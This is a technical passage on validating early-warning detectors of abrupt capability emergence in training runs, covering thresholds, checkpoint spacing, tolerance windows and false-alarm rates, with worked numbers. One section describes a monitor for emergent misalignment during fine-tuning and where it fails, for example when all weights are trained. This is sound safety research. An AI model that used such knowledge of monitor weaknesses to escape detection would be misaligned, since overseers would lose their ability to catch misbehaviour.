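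| First reaching 80% | about step 3,700 |
| First reaching 99% | about step 5,300 |

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses the first rule and notes that earlier researchers used the steepest slope or a threshold. An alarm at step 2,500 comes 2,800 steps before the transition under the last rule in the table, but 800 steps after it under the first.

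*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) shows how much the definition of an event can affect a result. The paper examines whether RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively use, changes before the model learns a task. One way to date the learning is to find when the log-probability of the correct answer has covered a set fraction of the distance from its initial to its final value. In a model with 405,000 parameters, RankMe changed first on 0% of the hard tasks when that fraction was 25%, and on 100% when it was 50%. In a model with 1.8 million parameters, the figures were 0% and 89%.

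The paper instead uses an accuracy of at least 50%, because at the halfway point in log-probability the models typically still answered at most 15% of questions correctly. That reason is sensible and doesn't depend on how well RankMe performs. Even so, the same measurements could support a claim of complete failure or complete success, depending on which criterion is used.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

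An absolute threshold dates an event to the first checkpoint where a score passes a fixed value, such as 80% accuracy. A relative threshold uses a fraction of the model's own best score. Relative thresholds give less consistent results, though they seem fairer to weak models.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, using 91 short tasks they wrote with exact answers. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital, and 38 chained simple operations, such as translating a word and then reversing it. They ran the tasks on saved checkpoints of ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters: four Pythia models, four OLMo models, and Amber and Crystal from the LLM360 project. They took about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training and report a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens.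 The spacing was probably wider for some models, since 20 checkpoints spread over a full trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart.

For each pair of models, they compared the order in which the tasks emerged, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. With an absolute threshold of 80% accuracy, the correlation averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. They then tried other definitions on nine of the models, which gave 36 pairs:

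| Definition of emergence | Average correlation | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| First reaches 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Reaches 80% accuracy and holds it for three checkpoints | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| First reaches 50% of the model's own best | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| First reaches 80% of the model's own best | 0.50 | 0.08 |

They explain that a weak model can reach a fraction of its own best score without being able to do the task. Several of the tasks have only 10 or 20 questions. If a model never gets more than two of 20 right, a single lucky answer takes it to half its best score, so the date when it reaches that level is close to random.

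Part of the difference may come from how they treated tasks that a model never learned, which all tie for last place in the order. Suppose two models fail to learn the same 30 of 90 tasks and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders. Their rank correlation is still about 0.69, because the same tasks come last for both. Relative thresholds rarely produce such a group, since a model always reaches a fraction of its own best score unless that best is zero. The 0.81 therefore reflects similarity in which tasks the models learn at all, as well as in when they learn them. A validator who only cares about timing should also compute the correlation over the tasks that both models learned.

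A relative threshold is also sensitive to outliers. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe first defined an event as reaching 50% of a run's maximum. This rule failed twice, once on grokking runs and once on a Pythia model with an outlier late in training. If a score settles at 9 and one faulty reading is 20, the threshold moves from 4.5 to 10, and the event is dated to the faulty checkpoint. Howe replaced the rule with absolute criteria. A relative rule also can't be applied until training ends, because the run's maximum isn't known before then.

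Absolute thresholds also have drawbacks. They require a test of a specific ability, and an all-or-nothing score can still jump when nothing inside the network changes abruptly. The threshold's value also determines which runs count as negative. A run that levels off at 70% accuracy contains an event under a 50% threshold, but under an 80% threshold it is a negative run, and any alarm raised during it is false.

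### Requiring the change to last

A single reading above a threshold can be noise, so Xu's grokking criterion requires three consecutive evaluations above it. In one run on the nested-brackets task, with a high learning rate, accuracy first crossed 98% at step 900, the same step as the detector's alarm, but did not hold there until step 11,900. The alarm has a lead time of 11,000 steps under the three-evaluation rule and none under a first-crossing rule. In each of the three runs at that learning rate, accuracy crossed the threshold 80 to 87 times.

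Language models have the same problem. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether training first on artificial data improves a model's score on BLiMP, a test of English grammar. For one model, the gain was 2.93 points at step 10,000, but it averaged −0.28 points over six checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 10,000 and was positive at only two of them.

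The drawback of a persistence rule depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Three consecutive public Pythia checkpoints span 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens, which is longer than the window in which induction heads formed in the models that Olsson and colleagues studied. The validator should also state whether it dates the event to the first or the third of the three checkpoints. The first is the better estimate of when the change happened, but someone watching the run live would not know about it until the third.

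### The time axis

Researchers plot training against steps, tokens or the logarithm of either. If two runs use different batch sizes, the one that changes first in steps may change second in tokens. Suppose one model trains on 1 million tokens per step and changes at step 4,000, while another trains on 2 million per step and changes at step 3,000. The second changes earlier in steps but later in tokens, at 6 billion against 4 billion.

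A logarithmic axis changes what looks sudden. If a score rises evenly in log time between steps 100 and 100,000, half of the rise falls in the first 3% of that range on a linear axis and looks like an early jump. A slow change between steps 60,000 and 70,000 takes up 10% of a linear axis that ends at step 100,000, but only about 1% of a logarithmic axis that runs from step 1 to step 100,000. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a transition on a linear time axis, using statistics on the correct and incorrect words in a model's output. An abrupt change that appears on only one axis is weak evidence of a transition, because the axis may have created it.

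### The checkpoint grid: the Ignition Index

Change-point algorithms usually count time in checkpoints, so unevenly spaced checkpoints implicitly determine the time axis, as a recent result on Pythia-410M shows.

*The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) measures how abruptly information appears from one layer of a network to the next. At each layer, Rahbar trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a grammatical or semantic property from the network's internal activity. The index is the steepness of an S-curve fitted to the probes' accuracy across layers. Rahbar computed it at 19 Pythia checkpoints and ran PELT on the series, with a minimum segment length of three checkpoints. For Pythia-410M, PELT detected a change at step 256, where the average index rose from 39.57 to 66.02. Rahbar interprets this as a previously unknown phase of training that comes before induction heads.

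The 19 checkpoints are at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, at steps 1,000 to 64,000 with each double the last, and at step 143,000:

| Part of training | Checkpoints | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0 to 128 | 9 | 0.1% |
| After step 128, up to step 2,000 | 4 | 1.3% |
| After step 2,000, up to step 143,000 | 6 | 98.6% |

PELT treats these 19 checkpoints as equally spaced. Because each segment must contain at least three checkpoints, a boundary can fall at only 14 of them, from step 4 to step 32,000, and eight of those are at or before step 512. PELT therefore could not have reported any change in the last 78% of training. The boundary it did report is the tenth checkpoint, the middle of the list.

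At best, "step 256" means that the change happened between steps 128 and 256, or between about 270 and 540 million tokens. If the boundary had been at step 32,000, the same method would have left an uncertainty of 16,000 steps, or about 34 billion tokens. Moving the boundary by one checkpoint halves or doubles the estimated time of the change.

The detected change also depends on one reading. Rahbar reports a peak near 300 at step 1,000 and calls it a likely artefact of curve fitting. Ten checkpoints follow the boundary if it includes step 256, and they average 66.02, for a total of about 660. Without the peak, the other nine average about 40, almost the same as before the boundary. The rise also did not last, since from step 4,000 the index mostly lies between 10 and 30, below where it started. In Pythia-1.4B, the index stayed between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000 and was near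 zero from step 4,000 onward, yet PELT reported no significant change. The evidence would be stronger if PELT found the same date after the outlier was removed and when run again on evenly spaced checkpoints.

The validator should also decide in advance which checkpoints to leave out. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the public checkpoint for step 116,000 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model is faulty, and excludes every measurement that uses it. The paper also starts its measurements at step 7,000, so that even its five-checkpoint history comes after the initial rise in the learning rate. Stated reasons like these justify an exclusion, but the validator should not remove inconvenient checkpoints after seeing the alarms.

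### Changes that the average loss hides

Defining an event also requires specifying the data on which the change should appear. If 2% of tokens depend on a new skill and their loss suddenly falls from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.08, which is easy to miss when many other skills are also improving.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed POLCA to find such changes. It first selects directions in weight space along which the loss surface curves most strongly at successive checkpoints. For each example *x* and direction *b*, it then estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along that direction:

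$$\text{POLCA}(x,b;\theta_t)\approx\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss along *b*, and the second is how far the weights moved along *b* between two checkpoints. The full method adds a correction for curvature. Summing these estimates over training gives each example one curve per direction, and a clustering algorithm groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

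Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the method on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. One of its skills is carrying a digit, which they could label exactly. When they clustered the ordinary loss curves, the clusters matched digit positions, but the best cluster for carrying was only 51% carries. With POLCA, the best cluster was 97% carries. Of the POLCA clusters, 35.5% had their breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss.

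The 35.5% depends on dating breakthroughs with the formula for greatest acceleration, which always returns a date, so it is not a count of confirmed transitions. The formula alone does not produce the high figure, however, because the control with random directions gave only 3.1%. The 97% is the best of many clusters across 50 directions, and random directions reached 90%. The evidence that subsets of data change at different times is good for this task but weaker for larger models. The language model the paper tested had 40 million parameters, and the method needs dense checkpoints and a compute-heavy calculation of the curvature.

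The average loss can stay smooth while the loss on a subset of the data changes suddenly. A detector that monitors only the average may therefore miss a real change, and an alarm raised while the average is smooth may be correct. The validator should name the subset or ability in the event's definition and not label a run negative just because its overall loss curve looks smooth.

### Setting the tolerance window

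A tolerance window should reflect how precisely the checkpoints can date anything. Suppose a Pythia model gains an ability at exactly step 4,500. Three sets of checkpoints from the same public suite would give three dates:

| Checkpoints used | First checkpoint with the ability | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Every public checkpoint | step 5,000 | 4,000 to 5,000 |
| Rahbar's 19 | step 8,000 | 4,000 to 8,000 |
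| The 27 in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) | step 13,000 | 3,000 to 13,000 |

If the detector and the event test use different checkpoints, two simultaneous changes can receive different dates. The difference is always smaller than the larger of the two gaps between checkpoints, so that gap is a natural minimum for the window. A narrower window could count a correct detection as an error because of checkpoint spacing alone. A wider window needs a justification, such as the detector averaging over several checkpoints on each side. If each checkpoint comes at twice the step of the previous one, the gap grows through training, so a fixed window of 1,000 steps would be too generous at step 256 and too strict at step 64,000.

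*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) applies this principle by setting each run's tolerance to the interval between evaluations in which the model first succeeded. The paper says this tests agreement between sampled times, not exact coincidence.

Lead times have the same limit. If an alarm comes one checkpoint before the event, the true lead could be anything from almost zero to almost two intervals. Coarse grids also make claims about order easier to satisfy. Liu and colleagues predicted that a composite task would emerge no earlier than its components, and this held in 54 of 76 cases. The rule counts ties as correct, and with checkpoints tens of billions of tokens apart, some of those 54 may be ties.

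Some events span an interval of training steps. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that Pythia-1B went from near chance to above 90% on BLiMP between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 60 to 2,000. The change that Rahbar detected at step 256 in the smaller Pythia-410M falls inside that range, but so do six of the 14 steps that PELT could have returned, so a step chosen at random from those 14 would match 43% of the time.

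Researchers who evaluate change-point algorithms on other kinds of data also allow a margin around the true date, as *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms* (2020) describes. They often summarise the matches with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that match an event with the share of events that have a matching alarm. *Toward Interpretable Evaluation Measures for Time Series Segmentation* (2025) points out that two sets of dates can both score a perfect 1 even if one has larger errors, because all errors inside the margin count the same. With a margin of 1,000 steps, for example, an error of 990 steps counts the same as an error of 10. The validator should therefore report the distances as well as the score.

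### Freezing the rules

A validator who tries enough detector settings will eventually find one that works by luck. Suppose each combination of metric, window and threshold has a 5% chance of producing an alarm near the event by luck. If the combinations are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.95^k$ for *k* combinations. That is 40% for 10 combinations and 95% for 60, which takes only six metrics, five window lengths and two thresholds. Results from real combinations are positively correlated, so the true chance is lower, but nobody can calculate it unless the validator reports every combination tried.

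Interpreting results flexibly has the same effect as trying many settings. Before collecting data, Rahbar predicted that the index would jump when induction heads form, at about step 2,000, and then keep rising. The alarm came at step 256, and the index later fell. Rahbar calls the prediction partially confirmed for the smaller model. If the prediction had included a tolerance window of one checkpoint, the result would have counted as a miss. The early change might still be real, but that would be a new hypothesis to test on other runs.

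Howe's label-free indicator shows the value of a second test. It gave a lead time of 34,200 steps on the runs used to validate it, but it failed on new runs, where it raised alarms even when the network could not generalise. It turned out to respond mainly to the changes Howe had made to training, not to the approach of the event.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) uses the earlier behaviour of particular attention heads to predict when abilities appear. It fixed its constants before measuring any of the held-out models. To check for luck, it repeated the prediction under the same rules with 200 randomly chosen heads. Their error was 42.5%, about what guessing would give, compared with 8.7% for the heads that the theory selected. This control covers only the choice of heads, not other choices made before the constants were fixed.

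A developer with one large run can choose settings on smaller models, freeze them, and score the large run once. The frozen rule should state how the threshold adapts to a new model, because the signal's typical size can change with network size, as it did in Wang and colleagues' grokking experiments. A threshold set as a multiple of the run's own baseline adapts better than a fixed value, provided the validator also fixes which checkpoints make up the baseline.

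## Measuring false alarms on runs where the change cannot happen

A rule that raises an alarm at step 100 of every training run catches every later transition with a long lead time, but its alarms carry no information. Testing the rule only on runs that contain the transition would not reveal this problem. Negative runs, where the transition cannot happen, are also needed because the rule raises false alarms on them.

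The value of an alarm depends on how often the detector fires on runs without the change. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs contain the change and a detector fires in all 10, for a hit rate of 100%. If it also fires in half of the other 90 runs, only 10 of its 55 alarms are correct, or 18%. If its false-alarm rate is 5% instead, about 69% of its alarms are correct.

Some early-warning results are based on almost no negative runs. In Xu's tests of the commutator defect, 12 of 13 runs on SCAN and 15 of 16 on the nested-brackets task grokked, which leaves one negative run per task. A detector that fires on 95% of negative runs would have a 5% chance of not firing on a single one.

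### Three kinds of negative run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* sorts negative runs by the reason the event is missing:

- A budget-censored run ended too early and would have reached the event with more training.
- A structurally blocked run learned the wrong structure, so more training would not help.
- A manufactured run is one that the experimenter builds so that the ability cannot form, either by removing the training signal it needs or by choosing an architecture that cannot support it.

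An alarm in a budget-censored run may be correct, because the change might have come after training stopped. Counting such alarms as false can make a good detector look bad, but these runs are the easiest to collect. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) proposes a quantity as an early warning because, 100 to 200 epochs before grokking, it separates runs that grokked from runs that did not. Its negative set is every run of the same architecture that failed to generalise within the training budget, and some of those might have grokked later. The negative set also includes all available network widths, while the grokked set includes only six chosen widths, so width may explain part of the separation.

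It helps to have a separate category for runs that nobody can classify yet. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) uses one for the related problem of deciding whether a measurement of a network's internals has settled by the time the network groks. Its procedure flags runs that are too short to judge and excludes those that generalised only partly. One of its automated tests checks that cutting a run short never makes the verdict more confident. The same rule would suit a false-alarm test, so that shortening a run never turns an undecided case into a negative.

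Structurally blocked runs can be the hardest to handle. In one of Howe's collections of grokking runs, the blocked runs showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before their transitions. No forecaster tested on that collection could keep its false-alarm rate to 5%.

Howe also requires at least five negative runs in both the fitting and testing data of every split, after a threshold fitted with a single negative run proved meaningless. Five is still few, since one false alarm among five is a 20% rate and a 5% limit therefore allows none.

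### Induction heads in runs that cannot form them

In manufactured runs, the reason for the missing event is explicit. Howe built such runs for induction heads, which depend on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and passes information about it to the induction head. Howe's simplest rule raises an alarm when a score for previous-token attention in the first layer reaches 0.10. The event counts as having occurred when the gain from copying repeated text is at least 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations.

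Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which the next token depends on the current one and passages repeat at varying distances. Thirty of them could learn induction, and the precursor rule fired before the event in all 30. Of the other 15, ten were trained on the same language without repetition, which removes any reason to learn induction, and five had only one layer. The rule did not fire in any of them. In the ten runs without repetition, the score peaked between 0.036 and 0.061.

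Howe had predicted that the precursor would form anyway in those ten runs and cause false alarms. The precursor didn't form because, in this language, a model needs only the current token to predict the next one when nothing repeats. Looking at the previous token helps only if there is something to copy. The absence of false alarms therefore depended on the language as well as on the rule.

To test this, Howe built a "trap" language in which the previous token also helps to predict the next one, so a previous-token head is useful even without induction. Two earlier attempts failed. One language was too hard for the models to learn, so a previous-token head did not help them, and the other had so much else to learn that induction did not form within the training budget. In the version that worked, the precursor rule fired in all 10 runs that could not learn induction, between steps 650 and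 4,400.

Howe's remedy, fixed before these runs, was to require two signals at the same evaluation. The previous-token score must pass its threshold, and the model must also show some early gain from copying. Behaviour alone was not reliable, since it briefly raised false alarms in 2 of the 10 trap-language runs that did learn induction. The results for the blocked runs were:

| Runs that cannot learn induction | Number | Precursor alone | Precursor and behaviour together |
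|---|---|---|---|
| Simple language, repetition removed | 10 | 0 alarms | 0 alarms |
| Simple language, one layer | 5 | 0 alarms | 0 alarms |
| Trap language | 10 | 10 alarms | 0 alarms |

The combined rule still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps in trap-language runs that learned induction. However, its zero false alarms are partly due to its design. A model that cannot copy should show no gain from copying, so the behavioural half of the rule should not fire in any run blocked this way. A harder test would use models that learn to copy a little and then stall below 2 nats. The rule also needs a known precursor and a test for the ability, so it cannot detect abilities that nobody has identified in advance.

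### Signals that fire whether or not a network groks

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) used runs that did not grok to test signals that can be computed without the right answers. They trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97, and all 15 seeds grokked at about step 12,600. As controls, they trained five copies on randomly shuffled answers, which leave no general rule to learn. Of the one-layer transformers they trained for 25,000 steps, 14 grokked and seven memorised the training data without generalising. One of those seven had the standard settings and six had weaker weight decay.

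Their detectors treat the first part of a run as a baseline and raise an alarm when the signal rises more than three standard deviations above the baseline's mean. Fourier concentration measures how close the weights are to single waves, which is the form the general solution takes. Spectral concentration measures how far a weight matrix relies on a few directions. The gradient norm is the size of the loss gradient. The results were:

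| Network and signal | Baseline (steps) | Alarms before grokking | Alarms in runs that never generalised | Median lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, Fourier concentration | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| | 10,000 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 2,500 |
| One hidden layer, gradient norm | 2,500 | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
| | 5,000 | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
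| | 10,000 | 3 of 15 | 3 of 5 | 0 |
| Transformer, Fourier concentration | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 7,625 |
| | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
| | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 7 | 1,000 |
| Transformer, spectral concentration | 2,500 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 3,125 |
| | 5,000 | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 1,625 |
| | 10,000 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 750 |

With a 10,000-step baseline, only nine transformers count, because the other five had already grokked by the time the detector could fire.

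Most of these rows would look excellent without the column for runs that never generalised. The Fourier signal in the simpler network also shows that a long lead can come from the choice of baseline length. The detector fires as soon as the baseline ends, so a shorter baseline gives a longer lead. In each of the signal's three rows, the baseline length and the median lead add up to 12,500 steps, almost exactly the time of grokking.

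Any steady upward drift will eventually cross a threshold set three standard deviations above the baseline mean. Suppose a noiseless signal rises linearly and the baseline lasts *W* steps. In units of the rise per step, the baseline's mean is 0.5*W* and its standard deviation is *W*/√12, or about 0.29*W*. The signal therefore crosses the threshold at step 0.5*W* + 3 × 0.29*W*, or about 1.37*W*, whatever its slope. With a 5,000-step baseline, the alarm would occur near step 6,800 in any such run, whether or not a transition was coming.

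Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of signal, baseline and threshold on the simpler network. Only one, which used the gradient norm with a 5,000-step baseline, caught every grokking run early without a false alarm. They call this result exploratory because they tried so many combinations. Results with other baselines support their caution, since the same signal fires in all five control runs with a shorter baseline and misses most grokking runs with a longer one.

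Neither set of controls is perfect. The networks with shuffled answers reached 90% accuracy on their training data but fell back to about 84% by the end, while the grokking networks reached 100%, so the two groups differ in how well they memorise as well as in whether they generalise. Some of the seven transformers may be budget-censored, meaning that they would have grokked with more training. Two of the three trained at a weight decay of 0.3 finished above 10% test accuracy, and transformers that did grok averaged about 16% accuracy 3,000 steps before their onset. An alarm in those two runs could therefore be an early warning of grokking after step 25,000, when training ended, rather than a false alarm.

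The effective rank of a key weight matrix (roughly, how many directions it uses) did separate the groups. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, it fell by about 60% in transformers that grokked and by 15–23% in those that did not. The steepest fall came about 900 steps after the onset, so this measure can confirm a transition only after it has begun. At step 10,000, the number of directions that carried 99% of the matrix's strength was 43 on average in seeds that had already grokked, 77 in seeds that would grok later, and 84 in the seed that never did, so a network that has yet to grok looks much like one that never will.

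### The spectral-edge controls and a late exception

A cleaner record comes from Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*. The signal comes from the 20 most recent weight updates. It measures how strongly they line up along each of their main directions, and tracks the gap between the second and third strengths. Xu trained 36 transformers, covering six arithmetic operations, with and without weight decay, on three seeds each:

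| Runs | Number | Gap shrank sharply | Average shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four operations that grok, with weight decay | 12 | 12 | 40-fold |
| The same operations, without weight decay | 12 | 0 | 1.2-fold |
| Two operations that do not grok, with weight decay | 6 | 1 | 1.5-fold |
| The same two operations, without weight decay | 6 | 0 | 1.1-fold |

The exception came at step 41,700, long after the other operations had grokked. It is unclear whether this was a false alarm. *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, an earlier paper by the same researcher, reports the same range of shrinkage for 12 grokking runs, but attributes its one exception to a different kind of control, a run on x² + y² without weight decay that grokked late. If that run grokked, the alarm was correct and the run was not a negative. The earlier paper's summary also reports 0% false positives, although its own count is 1 of 24. Anyone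 validating a detector needs a curve of accuracy against training step for every control, because reclassifying a single run can change the conclusion.

The 18 control runs without weight decay cannot show whether the signal responds to grokking or to weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the weaker update directions, so removing it changes the signal directly as well as preventing grokking. The six control runs that keep weight decay but use an operation that the network does not grok are a fairer test, and one of them showed the sharp change.

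The rule also has to distinguish a sudden fall in the gap from a slow one. In the earlier paper, the gap declined gradually throughout training in control runs on the brackets and SCAN tasks. A threshold on total shrinkage could count those declines as alarms, while a rule that requires a sharp fall would not. Before scoring the controls, the validator should choose between these rules and decide when in training to measure a run that has no grokking step.

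### How much a clean record proves

If a detector's true false-alarm rate is *p* and the negative runs are independent, the chance of no false alarms in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For more than about 20 runs this is close to 3/*n*. With one or more false alarms, the bound comes from the same binomial calculation:

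| False alarms observed | Highest rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 95% |
| 0 of 5 | 45% |
| 0 of 10 | 26% |
| 1 of 24 | 18% |
| 0 of 33 | 9% |
| 0 of 59 | 5% |

These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval for 0 of 10 would reach 31%.

Howe calls the false-alarm rates "certified". The properly composed rule raised no false alarms in 33 pooled manufactured runs, which is a better record than most detectors have, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% would take 59 clean runs. The two results of 0 in 10 are each compatible with a false alarm in one run out of four. The failure in the trap language is much clearer, since 10 alarms in 10 runs implies, at the same confidence, a rate of at least 74%.

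Pooling also hides differences between kinds of run. Across the same 33 runs, the precursor alone fired in 10, or 30%, but its rate was 0% in the simple language and 100% in the trap language. The 30% reflects only how many trap runs Howe included. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on false positives in AI-assisted science, argues that researchers should always state which negatives a false-positive rate refers to and the level at which they measured it.

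A false alarm rate per checkpoint differs from a rate per run, so it matters which one is measured. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested a monitor for emergent misalignment on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Emergent misalignment occurs when further training on a narrow task, such as giving bad financial advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. The monitor tracks how far the model's internal activity moves along seven directions linked to traits such as honesty and power-seeking. In 36 test runs, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of the checkpoints at which the model was still safe, or about five of 251.

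Each run had 13 checkpoints. If errors occurred independently at 2% per checkpoint, 23% of safe runs would contain at least one false alarm. The errors are probably not independent, and some may be early warnings in runs that later became misaligned, so the real figure could be much lower. A developer who has to respond to each alarm needs to know the false alarm rate per run.

One of the study's three test datasets was meant to cause misalignment but did not do so in these models, which provided 12 unplanned negative runs. A comparison of harmful and harmless versions of a fourth dataset showed that harmless training can also move a model's internal activity a long way, so the size of the movement alone was a poor alarm. In one model, two runs moved almost equally far along the main direction, but 4% of answers were misaligned in one and 29% in the other. The pattern of movement across all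 seven directions separated harmful from harmless runs better.

### When nobody can afford a negative run

These fine-tuning runs used only 1,000 examples each, so Nghiem and colleagues could run dozens. A developer pretraining a very large model usually has one run and no copy in which the change is blocked. Howe argues that removing a training signal or blocking an architecture is possible in principle at any scale, but a full-size copy would take about as much compute as the original. Public checkpoints do not provide the missing negative runs either. All five Pythia suites that Howe examined formed induction heads at about 2.1 billion tokens, so none is a negative run for that ability.

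Even a full-size blocked run might not be a clean control, because ordinary text is full of repetition and removing it all would affect much more than induction. When it is impossible to remove one factor alone, *Phantom Evidence* recommends using several imperfect controls and a bound based on how far they agree. For a large pretraining run, a validator could combine small models with the ability blocked, short fine-tuning runs on harmless data, and stretches of the main run in which a wide set of tests shows no change. The small models differ in scale, fine-tuning starts from a trained model, and the tests may miss a change. If the detector's alarm rates differ across these controls, the highest is the safest one to report.

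The validator measures a false alarm rate per checkpoint on quiet stretches and must scale it up to the whole run. A detector with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each checkpoint has a 14% chance of at least one over Pythia's 154 checkpoints, if the errors are independent.

Small negative runs are weak evidence about large models. Switching to the trap language changed only the data, but it raised the precursor's false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. In ordinary text, as in the trap language, the last two tokens predict the next one better than the last token alone does. The precursor on its own would therefore probably fire in a large language model whether or not induction was coming.

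Thresholds also transfer badly. Howe's thresholds fitted on modular arithmetic failed on handwritten digits, and vice versa. Nghiem and colleagues fitted their monitor on runs that trained only small added matrices. When they trained all the weights instead, the size of the movement levelled off within 10 steps in all four models, so it no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed. They conclude that a new architecture, training method or run length may require recalibration.

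Tuning a detector to avoid false alarms on small runs can make it miss events elsewhere. On grokking runs with handwritten digits, Howe built a forecaster from several signals that kept false alarms within 5% and gave a median warning of 10,400 steps. Its warning time collapsed in runs where Howe controlled the size of the weights, because the features that suppressed false alarms depended on that size. A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning in those runs, but was more prone to false alarms on look-alike negatives. A validator who moves a detector to a new training recipe should therefore remeasure both its hit rate and its false-alarm rate.

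False alarms on small models are evidence against a detector at any model size, unless there is a specific reason to think their cause disappears in larger models. Finding no false alarms on small models supports a narrower claim, such as "The detector raised no false alarms in 10 two-layer models trained without repetition, so we put its false alarm rate below 26% for such runs. We have no estimate for the full-size model."

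## Testing whether a detector agrees with itself

A developer with one large run and no negative runs can still test a detector by running it many times on the same checkpoints. If its dates reflect a real change in the model, they should stay roughly the same when the validator measures the model in slightly different ways. None of the checks below requires a true date:

| What the validator varies | Result that counts against the detector |
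|---|---|
| Window length, smoothing or penalty | The date appears at only one setting |
| Prompts, generated text or random noise in the estimate | The date moves or disappears with a new sample |
| Scoring rule, such as probability instead of accuracy | The jump flattens out |
| Which checkpoints to compare | The checkpoints just before and just after the date behave alike |
| The signal itself, such as weights instead of outputs | A signal that should respond shows no change near the date |
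| The data, replaced by an artificial series with no transition | The detector finds as many dates in the artificial series |

The validator should choose the range of settings in advance and report all the results, because picking the best one afterwards would defeat the purpose of freezing the rules. For example, three window lengths, four sets of prompts and two scoring rules give 24 versions of a detector. Reporting that the date stayed within the tolerance window in 20 of 24 versions is informative, but those 20 results are not independent confirmations, since all 24 versions use the same checkpoints.

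A detector that reports many dates is also more likely to agree with itself by chance. Suppose it reports five dates in a run of 143 checkpoints, and dates within three checkpoints of each other count as a match. The five windows cover up to 35 checkpoints, or 24% of the run. If the detector then reported five random dates on a second set of prompts, about one of them would match.

### Pythia peaks that disappear with a longer window

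Arnold and colleagues ran such a check on the public Pythia checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps. They used seven very short prompts, including "I", "You", "?" and an empty prompt, and sampled 1,536 ten-token outputs per prompt at each checkpoint. With *L* = 1, which compares each checkpoint only with the next, the average dissimilarity score had clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000.

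Each of the three peaks came from a single unusual checkpoint, where the model's outputs changed sharply and then returned to nearly their earlier distribution at the next checkpoint. Arnold and colleagues confirmed this by directly comparing the checkpoints on either side of each unusual one. They conclude that these peaks do not separate two lasting phases of behaviour.

A small example shows why the window length matters. Suppose a model normally gives two possible answers probabilities of (0.9, 0.1). At one checkpoint these flip to (0.1, 0.9), then flip back. With *L* = 1, the score compares the two distributions directly and equals 0.64. With *L* = 3, the side containing the odd checkpoint averages one flipped distribution with two normal ones, which gives (0.63, 0.37). The score against (0.9, 0.1) is then only about 0.10. If the flip is permanent, every checkpoint after the date has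 the new distribution, and averaging changes nothing:

| Window *L* | Permanent switch | One odd checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.03 |

The score at *L* = 1 does not distinguish the two cases. The odd checkpoint even produces two neighbouring scores of 0.64, one for the change and one for the return. Comparing the checkpoints on either side of it distinguishes the cases, because the score is 0 if the model has returned to its old behaviour and 0.64 if it has not.

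A longer window does not prove that a change lasted. If the flip continued for three checkpoints before reversing, the score at *L* = 6 would reach 0.19, which could be mistaken for a modest transition.

The error bars for individual prompts in this experiment were almost negligible, so the peaks came from real differences between the three checkpoints and their neighbours, not from sampling noise. Precise measurement does not prevent this error, because a validator can accurately measure an unrepresentative checkpoint.

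Arnold and colleagues also applied the score to the model's weights. They sorted the attention weights of each layer into 10,000 bins and compared the resulting distributions with *L* = 6, as they did for the outputs. The approximate positions of the peaks were:

| Step | Weights, *L* = 6 | Outputs, *L* = 6 | Short-prompt outputs, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Layer 5 | No matching peak | Odd checkpoint |
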